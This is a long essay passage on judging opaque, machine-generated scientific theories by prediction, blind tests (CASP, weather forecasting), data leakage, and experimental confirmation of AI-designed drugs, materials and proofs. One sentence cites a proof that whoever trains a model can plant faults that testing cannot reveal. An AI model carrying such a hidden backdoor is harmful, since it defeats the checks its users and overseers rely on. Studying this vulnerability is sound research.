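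Reviewers of the superconductor theory cannot make the comparison, because nobody knows how many of its ten million symbols the author could have adjusted. Counting the numbers inside the program might not help either. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly but still predicts well. Reviewers also cannot follow Keynes and weigh the author's other grounds, because they do not understand those grounds. So even someone who agrees with Keynes about readable theories has a reason to ask for predictions from this one.

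Prediction has one disadvantage. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that people are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data if the theory came afterwards. An author whose theory already predicts 90 kelvin may be tempted to make the data match. The obvious precaution is for laboratories that have not seen the predictions to make the measurements.

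### What 300 correct predictions show

Suppose chemists list 20,000 compounds they know how to make and choose 300 at random. The author publishes the program's predictions for these, the laboratories make the compounds, and every measured temperature is within 5 kelvin of the prediction. A program that failed on 1% of the list would pass all 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The chemists can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

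This calculation assumes that the author entered only one program. If an author secretly entered 60 versions that each had a 1% failure rate and failed independently, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one had a perfect record.

The 1% limit also applies only to materials drawn in the same way, from the chemists' list. We can see what would support predictions about other materials by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that the program is right everywhere, and the second is that it merely interpolates, so that it is right about materials similar to those in its data and unreliable elsewhere. A sceptic might start by thinking the second hypothesis 1,000 times as likely as the first.

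A test changes these odds only if the two hypotheses give different chances of passing it. Under both, chemists would expect the program to succeed on the 300 compounds, so those tests don't change the odds. Now suppose the chemists test an extrapolation, a kind of case on which nobody has tested the program, such as a compound from a new family. Allowing for laboratory errors, a program that is right everywhere would pass 99% of the time, and one that only interpolates would pass 1% of the time.

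| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Odds that the program is right everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 1,000 |
| 300 ordinary tests passed | 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| One extrapolation test passed | 99 | about 1 to 10 |
| A second extrapolation test passed | 99 | nearly 10 to 1 |

The second factor of 99 applies only if the tests are independent. If an interpolating program passed the first test because the new family happened to resemble an old one, it might have an 80% chance of passing another test in the same family. The second success would multiply the odds by only 99/80, to about 1 to 8. The chemists should choose a different kind of extrapolation for each test.

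The final odds also compare only two hypotheses, that the program is right everywhere and that it merely interpolates. A program that is right up to 200 gigapascals and wrong above it would pass both tests if neither went beyond that pressure. The tests would therefore favour this third hypothesis over interpolation just as strongly as they favour "right everywhere".

In 2018, Valentin Stanev and colleagues used a database of more than 12,000 materials to train programs that predict superconductivity from composition. One program predicted with about 92% accuracy whether materials held back from training would superconduct above 10 kelvin. But programs trained on one family of superconductors, such as the copper oxides, could not predict the temperatures at which other families superconduct. An author could try a historical version of this test by rebuilding the superconductor program from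 data published before 1986 and testing it on copper oxides. That test would be out-of-sample but not blind, because the author knows that copper oxides were found to superconduct in 1986 and may have designed the program accordingly.

### Blind tests of protein structure

Biologists have run large blind tests of protein structure prediction since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding the shape in a laboratory can take years. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes how programs that predicted shapes seemed to be improving rapidly in the early 1990s but did poorly in practice. Some of their reported successes may have concerned structures the researchers already knew. John Moult and other scientists responded by founding the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).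 Every two years, laboratories share the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet released, and research groups submit predicted shapes. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing who made them.

The main score, GDT-TS, measures how much of the predicted chain is close to its true position. Assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure and find the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of these four percentages, so 60, 85, 95 and 100 give a score of 85. A random shape would score roughly 20, a score of 50 means that the overall shape is right, and a prediction that scores above 95 is as accurate as a laboratory structure.

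In 2018, the best predictions for the hardest proteins scored a little over 60. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 achieved a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins. The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, remarked that the anonymous group was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". A test in Lupas's laboratory ruled out cheating, because nobody knew the answer in advance. The laboratory had X-ray data on a membrane protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out the structure from them. With AlphaFold2's prediction as a starting point, it solved the structure easily.

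Progress on single proteins has since slowed, partly because little remains to improve. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that for every single-protein target in the 2024 round, at least one group predicted the right overall fold. Some of the remaining errors look like failures of extrapolation. One target was a fragment of a protein from a bird virus, and the fragment does not occur on its own in nature. Most programs predicted that one end would stick out as a long spiral, as it probably does in the whole protein, but in the laboratory it folded back on itself.

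CASP results are much weaker outside single proteins. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* reports that many 2024 predictions for single RNA molecules had the right overall shape, but even the best predictions for assemblies of several RNA molecules rarely did. CASP (2026) adds that deep learning was usually no better than older methods on RNA, and that both failed badly when no related structure was available. It also lists antibodies bound to their targets as a major area of failure. An average score over all proteins would not show these weaknesses, so the organisers designed the 2026 round to focus on them.

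That round ended with a conference in Rome around the end of November 2026. Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026) reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, the category that covers antibodies. Its system runs several prediction programs and selects among their predictions. The report relies on the supercomputing centre's own account and gives rankings but no scores. A team can come first in a category where every team does badly, so the ranking does not show whether anyone has overcome the problem with antibodies.

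*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that CASP's proteins are harder to predict on average than a randomly chosen new structure, so the scores probably understate how well the programs do on ordinary proteins. But all of CASP's proteins come from laboratories that had determined a structure or expected to. The scores are therefore weak evidence about proteins whose structures no laboratory method can determine, which are also the ones for which a prediction would be most useful.

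CASP also tests how well programs estimate the accuracy of their own protein predictions, and has found these estimates consistently reliable. A similar test could work for the superconductor program. If it gave a range for each temperature with 95% confidence, about 95% of the measured temperatures should fall inside their ranges.

### Scoring weather forecasts

Weather forecasts are tested every day against weather that had not yet happened when they were made. Traditional forecasting programs use the physical laws that govern air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models learn from past records how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and nobody can write down the rules they have learned.

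Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of weather data ending in 2017. Its developers compared its forecasts of later weather with those of the leading physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a quantity such as temperature or wind, a height in the atmosphere and a number of days ahead. The test was out-of-sample but not blind, because the later weather had already happened when the developers built the model.

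Daily weather forecasts are made before the outcome is known. ECMWF has run an AI model alongside its physical one since February 2025, and reported improvements of up to 20% on measures that included the tracks of tropical cyclones. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a newer Google DeepMind model misplaced storms by an average of 165 nautical miles five days ahead, compared with 360 for the main American physical model, according to a preliminary tally by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. The American weather service began using its own AI model that December, and reported that it was better than the physical model at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones but worse at predicting their intensity.

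One reason may be that the strongest storms are rare, so a model has few to learn from. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed every cyclone of categories 3 to 5 from a model's training data and then tested it on storms of category 5, the strongest. It predicted much weaker ones. But when they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some strong storms in that basin, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The model extrapolated much better to new places than to unfamiliar strengths. The researchers had to run the experiment to learn this because they could not see it by inspecting the model.

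A physical model has an advantage in unprecedented weather because the same physical laws apply in a record storm as on an ordinary day. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's physical model beat leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, though the AI models did better on average. Forecasters can therefore use the AI model most of the time and check it against the physical one when a forecast approaches a record. Users of the superconductor program have no such theory to check its predictions for the copper oxides against.

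### When the answers leak

A test on old data is only out-of-sample if the answers played no part in building the model. If they did, researchers call it data leakage. In 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed reports of leakage and found 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their later count reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The counts include only papers in which other researchers had noticed the problem, so the true number is probably higher.

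Leakage can be subtle. In one of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples, a model predicted which patients had high blood pressure, and its inputs included whether a patient was taking drugs for it. They also re-examined studies claiming that complex machine-learning models could predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. Some of the researchers had filled gaps in their data using the training and test cases together, which let information about the test cases into the model. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than decades-old methods.

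Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. In 2025, David Graber and colleagues examined a standard test for programs that predict how strongly a drug will bind to a protein. About half of the test cases had a very similar case in the usual training data, and leading programs did worse when the team retrained them without the overlap. The same could easily happen with superconductors, because databases list many slight variants of the same compound. A program trained on a copper oxide with 6.90 oxygen atoms per formula unit does not need a theory to predict the transition temperature of one with 6.95. A fair test would hold back the whole family of variants and compare the program with a simple rule that copies the temperature of the most similar known compound.

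IBM has released the training data for its Granite models, so others can search it for leaks. But even where developers allow a search, it can miss a leak, because the AI system may have seen the result in another language or formulation, as Mossel points out. Comparing a system's performance on older and newer results is one way around this. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* relays a *Nature* report that some scientists suspect language models of partly reproducing training data in their work on proteins. Even if OpenAI's model largely copied known proteins, 11% of its designs did bind to their targets in the laboratory, but that success rate would then be a poor guide to how the model would do on a target unlike any in its data.

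A blind prediction, made before the outcome exists, is a much better safeguard than an assurance that researchers held data back, because the outcome cannot have leaked.

### Models that agree until conditions change

Even without leakage, models that do equally well on a test can make different predictions about new kinds of cases. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed this in 2020 with image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out images, but their accuracy varied much more on blurred or otherwise altered ones, and no one could have told from the ordinary test which would do best on those.

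D'Amour and colleagues also gave an example from epidemiology, where the reason is easy to see. In a simple model of an epidemic, each infected person infects b others per day at first and recovers at a rate of g per day. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate of b − g, so early data reveal only the difference. Both of these versions give 10% growth a day:

- With b = 0.2 and g = 0.1, people are infectious for ten days on average. At the peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once, and about 80% catch the disease in the end.
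- With b = 0.6 and g = 0.5, people are infectious for two days on average. The peak is about 1.5%, and about 31% catch the disease in the end.

Early case counts, however many, could not distinguish the versions of the epidemic model. But anyone who understands the model knows to measure how long people stay infectious. A readable theory helps its users find the test that would separate it from its rivals. With two opaque programs that predict the properties of materials, researchers can only search for materials on which the predictions differ and then measure those. This is still a good strategy, and far more efficient than testing materials at random, but it requires a rival program and cannot reveal a mistake that both programs share.

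Testing also has a theoretical limit. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant faults that no feasible amount of input–output testing will reveal.

### Does success credit the theory or the program?

Suppose that the superconductor program passes every test, including several extrapolations. It may still be the case that its author has shown nothing about the theory:

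1. A correct prediction supports a theory only if the theory makes that prediction.
2. Nobody can derive the program's temperatures from the theory.
3. So nobody has good reason to think that the theory makes those predictions.
4. So the program's success gives nobody good reason to believe the theory.

The weak point is the move from the second step to the third, because people can have good reason to think that a derivation exists without being able to follow it. A proof checker could certify one if the author wrote it in a formal language. Reviewers might also find indirect evidence if the author used a fixed procedure to turn the theory's text into the program. They could delete a random tenth of the text, repeat the procedure and test whether the deleted passages contributed to the program's accuracy. But deleting part of a long table of numbers would also reduce accuracy, so the experiment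 could not show that the passages' claims about electrons are true.

The objection is therefore right as things stand, though the author could do something about it. Even then, correct predictions would not support every part of the theory equally. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier correctly predicted where astronomers would find Neptune, although he assumed that it was much farther from the Sun than it is. Philosophers who think that predictive success is a sign of truth usually reply that it supports only the parts of a theory that produced the prediction. Readers of Le Verrier's calculation can identify those parts, but readers of the superconductor theory cannot. They could adopt a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Gauvain Leconte, that predictive success justifies believing that some part of a theory is true without showing which part.

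An instrumentalist would reply that none of this matters, because theories are tools for making predictions. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar attitude to programs such as AlphaFold2, which it calls oracles. Scientists with this attitude accept the opacity and value accurate predictions above understanding how the program reaches them. Kaiser and colleagues think this suits the search for new facts, but warn that an oracle finds correlations, which may not reflect how one thing depends on another.

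Bas van Fraassen defended a more careful view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He agreed with realists that a theory's claims about electrons are literally true or false, but held that science need not settle which. To accept a theory, scientists need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that what it says about observable things is true. Someone could accept the 1957 theory of superconductivity on these terms without deciding whether electrons form pairs.

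Van Fraassen's view does not easily extend to the superconductor theory, because scientists can judge a theory's observable claims only if they know what those claims are. Here they know only what the program predicts. They could call the program empirically adequate, but they would then have no use for the theory's ten million symbols, and the journal might as well publish the program alone. Instrumentalists who make this reply concede that the theory earns no credit. That is acceptable to a laboratory that wants a list of promising materials, but not to a physicist who wanted to know why they superconduct.

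It is also unclear whether the predictions of such a program count as scientific knowledge before anyone has tested them. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* raises this question about AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, most of which biologists use without testing. The paper compares AlphaFold to a "science guru" who keeps correctly predicting discoveries that will win Nobel Prizes, and finds it implausible that this record alone would make the guru's predictions knowledge. It adds that knowing AlphaFold is usually right is like knowing that most lottery tickets lose, which is not enough to know that a particular ticket will lose.

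The lottery comparison is unfair to AlphaFold. Every ticket has the same chance whatever is printed on it, whereas AlphaFold's answer depends on the protein's sequence and comes with an estimate of its own accuracy. The paper concludes that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, because scientific knowledge can include things that are opaque to every human, including whatever principle AlphaFold has found. By that reasoning, the unknown principle inside the superconductor program would be part of science, while the author's written theory might be unrelated to that principle.

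Instrumentalists also need more evidence than they may expect. Van Fraassen's standard of empirical adequacy covers every observable fact, including the temperatures of compounds that nobody has made yet. A program that is right about 300 ordinary compounds but wrong about a new family does not meet it. An instrumentalist who wants to rely on the program for that family therefore needs the extrapolation tests as much as a realist does.

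## Experimental confirmation

Someone can doubt every line of the superconductor theory and still accept that a certain copper oxide superconducts at 90 kelvin, because a laboratory has measured it. This suggests that scientists could let opaque sources propose anything and accept a proposal once ordinary experiments have confirmed it. Medicine has followed a similar policy for decades, but it works only for claims that experiments can test.

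### Discovery and justification

The terms used to describe the policy come from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 distinguished the context of discovery, how people come to think of a hypothesis, from the context of justification, how they defend it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the idea behind the distinction became common in the nineteenth century, when more scientists began to judge hypotheses by comparing their consequences with observation. Earlier writers such as Francis Bacon had expected a proper method of discovery to guarantee its own results. Mo uses the example of August Kekulé, who claimed to have thought of benzene's ring structure in a dream. Chemists judged the ring by what it implied, for instance that replacing any one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms gives the same compound.

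The philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) applied the distinction to deep learning. Philosophers tend to be pessimistic about opaque systems and scientists optimistic, and Duede thinks the philosophers have neglected how scientists actually use them. The argument is roughly this:

1. How someone came to think of a claim does not affect whether the evidence for it is good.
2. The opacity of a deep-learning system is opacity about how it arrived at its output.
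3. Scientists can treat the output as a suggestion, then justify the claim by experiment or proof without relying on the system.
4. A claim justified in this way is as secure as if a person had thought of it.

In one of Duede's cases, a neural network at DeepMind learned to predict a property of knots, called the signature, from measurements of their geometry. Mathematicians found which measurements mattered most to its predictions and guessed a formula connecting them with the signature. Their first guess was false, but they corrected it and proved the new version with a proof that doesn't depend on the network.

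A molecule's origin affects how much a chemist should trust an early test result. *SyntheMol-RL* describes a program that designs antibiotics. Chemists made 38 of its molecules, and at a low concentration 11 of them (29%) stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing. Ordinary screening of chemical collections succeeds about 1% of the time. Suppose a quick test detects 95% of working antibiotics but also wrongly passes 5% of the others. If a molecule from an ordinary collection passes, the chance that it works is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%. For one of the program's molecules, the chance is about 89%. The chemist needs to know only the source's success rate, not its reasoning. More testing soon makes the origin unimportant. If the errors are independent, three passes raise the ordinary molecule's chance to nearly 99%.

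*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) says that AlphaFold won funding partly because its developers had theoretical reasons to expect accurate structures before anyone had tested it on a large scale. Arabatzis, in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, holds that the contexts of discovery and justification cannot be separated. But a modest version of the distinction survives. *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) discusses Paul Hoyningen-Huene's suggestion that the distinction is mainly useful for separating descriptions of how scientists reasoned from judgments of whether they reasoned well.

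A more practical difficulty is that scientists often skip the experiments. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* says that drug designers feed AlphaFold's structures into other programs, which generate molecules to fit them. Laboratories later test some of the molecules but usually not the structures, because the point of using AlphaFold was to avoid measuring them. Mo cites a 2025 comparison of AlphaFold 3's predictions with 74 structures of GPCRs, a family of proteins on which many drugs act. The predictions got the overall shape of the proteins right but often misplaced the small molecules that bind to them.

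Filters can catch some errors without an experiment. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. According to *From Hallucination to Reliability*, the program's developers trained a separate part of it to estimate errors, and also favour candidate structures that leave more of the chain exposed to water. They could do this because biologists already knew how such stretches behave. Nobody knows enough about the superconductor theory's concepts to build an equivalent filter.

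Some claims have no justification apart from the reasoning that produced them. Suppose an opaque program calculates that a new type of nuclear reactor will melt down less than once in a million years of operation. To be 95% confident of this from experience alone, engineers would need about three million reactor-years without a meltdown, and all the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000. The figure therefore depends on the accuracy of the program's list of ways the reactor could fail and its estimate of how likely each one is. Anyone who accepts the figure without examining these is relying on the program for justification, which Duede's argument does not support.

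### Drugs whose mechanism nobody knew

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could fully explain, such as metformin, the diabetes drug in Carter's example. A British trial published in 1998 randomly assigned overweight patients to metformin or to treatment based mainly on diet. Over about ten years, the death rate was roughly 36% lower in the metformin group. The US Food and Drug Administration approved another such treatment, the cholesterol drug ezetimibe, in 2002, after randomised trials in which it lowered LDL cholesterol by about 18%. Researchers knew that it stopped the intestine from absorbing cholesterol, but they did not identify the protein responsible until 2004.

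A randomised trial can test whether a drug works even if nobody knows how it works. If chance alone decides who gets the drug, the two groups will tend to be alike in age, diet, genes and everything else, including factors nobody has thought of. A difference in outcome then comes from either the drug or chance, and statisticians can calculate how likely chance is to produce a difference that large.

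Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Patients with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress them. In a randomised trial of 1,498 patients, 63 of those taking the drugs died, compared with 26 taking a placebo.

US law requires a company to show that its drug is safe and to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The FDA has traditionally expected two convincing trials, though the law also allows one with supporting evidence. The company must specify what the drug contains, show that it can make every batch to the same standard, and study the drug's toxicity before giving it to people. It does not have to explain why the drug works, but if the mechanism is unknown, it must state this on the label. Companies don't have to justify how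 they found the molecule either, and the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI excluded drug discovery from its scope.

Drug approval is a narrow precedent, because regulators approve one drug for certain patients, not whatever its source proposes next. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* points out that science can know that paracetamol reduces fever without knowing how, but this does not mean it knows the drug will reduce a particular patient's fever. The general claim is based on many people having taken the same drug. When AlphaFold predicts the structure of a protein that nobody has measured, there are no earlier trials of that protein, only successes with others.

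### From the program to the clinic

Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues reported in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025) that they had used AI to generate more than 36 million compounds that might kill bacteria. They used other programs to discard those that looked toxic, hard to make or too similar to known antibiotics. Chemists made 24 of the rest, and seven worked in the laboratory. Of these seven, NG1 also reduced drug-resistant gonorrhoea infections in mice, and DN1 reduced infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant form of *S. aureus*. AIhub's *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* (2025) reports that the nonprofit Phare Bio was still modifying both compounds to make them suitable for further tests.

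Other searches have produced active compounds. *Transfer learning enables discovery of sub-micromolar antibacterials for ESKAPE pathogens* describes screening more than a billion compounds by computer and testing 156, of which 54% were active against the bacterium *E. coli*. This rate is not comparable with the 29% for SyntheMol-RL, because the study counted compounds as active even if they needed up to eight times the concentration. *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea* (Nahas, 2026) describes an antibiotic, picked by AI from six million molecules, that cured an infection in a laboratory model of human tissue. None of these results shows that a compound is safe or effective in patients.

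AI-designed drugs for other diseases have gone further. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), its developer, says that AI chose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, those taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. The trial mainly tested safety, and each of its four groups had only about 18 patients, so the difference in lung function is more a reason for a larger trial than proof of a benefit.

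Insilico announced that larger trial, which will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, in July 2026. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as hoping to "outperform the standard of care". But the trial compares rentosertib with a placebo, so it will not directly show whether the drug is better than existing treatments.

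World Pharma Today's *AI crafted pill succeeds trials of plaque psoriasis patients* reports that zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, succeeded in two late-stage trials in December 2025, with more than half of patients having clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The pill's maker, Takeda, planned to apply for approval in 2026.

### New materials that were not new

An experiment confirms a proposal only if somebody interprets the result correctly. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley where robots mix and heat powders to make compounds that computers have predicted. A program then identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays and adjusts the recipe if the product is wrong. The team reported that A-Lab made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17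 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the 43 materials was new. Their count included two more that had been added with human help. In their view, the program had misidentified most of the products, and chemists already knew the rest.

Many of the errors had a common cause. The predicted crystals had each metal in its own set of positions, but in real crystals two similar metals often share positions at random, and the result is often a material chemists already know. X-rays scatter from electrons, so the two arrangements can produce almost identical X-ray patterns if the metals have nearly the same number of electrons. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials of this kind. They also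 objected to looking only for evidence that fits a claim. A chemist who expects a new compound should also check whether the starting powders, or known products of them, would explain the X-ray pattern equally well.

The A-Lab team has since published *Author Correction*, which Helix (2026) dates to January 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and the paper's title no longer includes the word "novel".

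In the correction, the researchers accept the criticism about novelty. The correction does not settle whether A-Lab made the intended ordered crystals, and X-ray patterns alone may not be enough to settle it. The case matters for Duede's argument because it shows that a laboratory test is not automatically an independent check. One program chose the targets and another judged whether the robots had made them, and it took chemists who knew what else the powders could contain to find the mistakes.

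### Designs that work in simulation

Sometimes a simulation provides the first test. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a program to search for better gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny changes in distance. In 2025 they published more than 50 designs that, in simulation, outperformed the best human designs for next-generation detectors. Adhikari's team could not understand some of the early designs and spent months working out why one was so sensitive. That design sent the light around an extra ring three kilometres long, which probably reduced quantum noise in a way Russian physicists had described decades earlier.

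The physicists had good reason to take the design seriously before they understood it, because the simulation used well-tested equations for light and mirrors. They could also check the design in a different simulator, in case the program had exploited a bug. The superconductor program is not based on well-tested equations.

A simulation can leave out something that matters, so the final test is to build the device, which is feasible for a small experiment. Another program from Krenn's group designed a simpler way to entangle particles (link their quantum states) that have never interacted. Krenn initially thought the design must be wrong, but a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it in 2024, and it worked. A full-size gravitational-wave detector would cost more than a billion dollars, so nobody will build 50 designs to compare them.

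### The idle clause

Even a perfect series of experiments confirms a theory only in part. Suppose that the superconductor theory does imply the program's temperatures, and that its author adds a sentence: whenever a material starts to superconduct, an undetectable particle appears at the centre of the Sun. The longer theory implies the same temperatures, so it passes every test that the shorter one passes. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction.

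Probability explains what has happened. Say a reviewer initially gives the original theory a 10% chance of being true and the claim about the particle, independently, a 50% chance. If the theory is true, the compounds will pass all the tests, and if it is false, they have a 1% chance of passing. When they pass, these are the results:

| Claim | Probability before the tests | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
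| The original theory | 10% | about 92% |
| The original theory and the particle | 5% | about 46% |
| The particle | 50% | 50% |

Although the tests provide no evidence for the particle, they make the longer theory about nine times as probable as it was, only because they support the original theory it contains.

Readers who understand a theory can often find and remove the parts that don't affect its predictions. Isaac Newton held that the centre of the solar system was at absolute rest, but his laws predict the same motions within the solar system if the whole system moves at a constant velocity. Physicists could therefore see from the laws themselves that no observation of the planets could support his claim.

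Nobody can search the superconductor theory's ten million symbols for idle clauses in this way. A proof checker would help somewhat if the author wrote the theory formally, because Lean lists the axioms each proof depends on, and an axiom that no prediction uses is idle. But idle material is easy to disguise. Suppose A is the principle the predictions need and X is the claim about the particle. The author could replace them with two axioms, "X" and "if X then A". Every prediction would then depend on both axioms, although together they are logically equivalent to A and X. A machine that assembled its theory by trial and error could do this without anyone intending it.

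The extra clause about the particle is harmless as long as people use the theory only to predict temperatures, but it becomes dangerous if they use the theory for something else. If the author later argued from the particle's existence that a new type of reactor was safe, the confirmed temperatures would be no reason to believe that claim.

### What experiments cannot reach

Experiments can almost replace understanding when a claim is easy to test repeatedly, such as the claim that a compound kills bacteria. A journal can require test results before it publishes the claim. If reviewers can't understand the source, some laboratory time may be wasted, but no one need reach a false conclusion about the compound.

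When tests are expensive or slow, someone has to choose which proposals to test. Drug developers do this in stages, using cheap tests in lab dishes and animals to decide whether a trial in people is worthwhile. Mo recommends a similar approach for research by AI agents, with automated checks on everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged results, and full review where the stakes are high. Even a sensible system of this kind can reject a good proposal, because a source whose reasoning reviewers can't follow cannot show them why a candidate that looks unpromising is worth an expensive trial.

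Some claims are about events that nobody can repeat or would dare to cause, but past events may have left traces. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and about a decade later geologists identified a crater of the right age in Mexico. An opaque theory about the past could earn some credit in the same way, by correctly predicting where geologists will find evidence.

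Scientists can also test a method on cases where they know the answer. Nobody can check a picture of a black hole directly, so before the Event Horizon Telescope team published the first one in 2019, they tested their software on simulated data from known shapes, including a ring, a disc and two separate blobs. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that scientists can also judge opaque machine-learning methods by their performance and regard them as reliable under specified conditions. For black holes, physicists can use theories they understand to decide which simulated cases resemble the real one, but nobody could do this for the superconductor theory.

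Engineers can test a reactor's pumps, valves and cooling systems separately, but they still need an argument that the results together show the reactor is safe. If that argument is opaque and no proof checker or experiment can substitute for it, the only remaining check is the traditional one of having competent people follow the reasoning. A journal could still publish the claim as a conjecture, but a regulator should refuse to license the reactor on that basis.

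A prediction that something is safe needs more support than a warning does before anyone acts on it. If an opaque program predicts that a laboratory virus could spread among people, the laboratory can tighten its precautions with modest effort, even if it is not convinced that the prediction is right. But if the program wrongly predicts that releasing the virus would be harmless, the release could kill people and could not be undone. It is reasonable to ask for an argument that somebody can follow before relying on that prediction.

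## Explaining an accepted result afterwards

Mathematicians have accepted the Riemann hypothesis without an argument that anyone has followed from start to finish, and they are now trying to produce one. If a proof checker or an experiment can show that a result is right, perhaps understanding can come later.

### Shortening and translating the Riemann proof

In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Levent Alpöge predicted that the argument in his 17 million lines of code would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Volunteers soon started a project called rh-trim to map the code and cut it down. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds the tools it needs. The volunteers deleted everything the final theorems did not depend on, but this removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

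On 25 November 2026, five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions of the proof, written by Claude. One has about 76,000 lines and was written only to be short. The other has about 300,000 lines, with notes to guide readers. Sernau told ITHome that he could not reveal much about the method. He said it worked well to replace each definition with its full contents, look for simplifications in the long, flat proof, and then condense it again. This exposes repetition that definitions hide, as when two distant files prove much the same fact in different terms. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the short version takes an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core computer. When Sernau released it, no mathematician had read it through.

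Other groups have been translating the proof into prose. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Siniša Slijepčević of the University of Zagreb says that about a dozen overviews appeared within 24 hours but covered only the most accessible 15 to 20% of the proof. The hard part was constructing an object called the theta tower. Several dozen AI agents worked on it for four days, while mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two other full translations, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, which AI largely wrote and nobody has independently reviewed in full. Many news reports gave the length of a written proof as 250,000 pages, but according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said on 23 November that this was a joke.

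Michael Rubinstein's guide sets out the basic argument in 15 steps. A central idea of the proof is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be large. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000,000 is either 0 or at least 1,000,000 in size, so showing that it is smaller than that proves it is 0. The proof uses a far more elaborate version of this idea. The guide's second draft ran to 265 pages, and one central step still depended on 13 assumptions that it did not prove.

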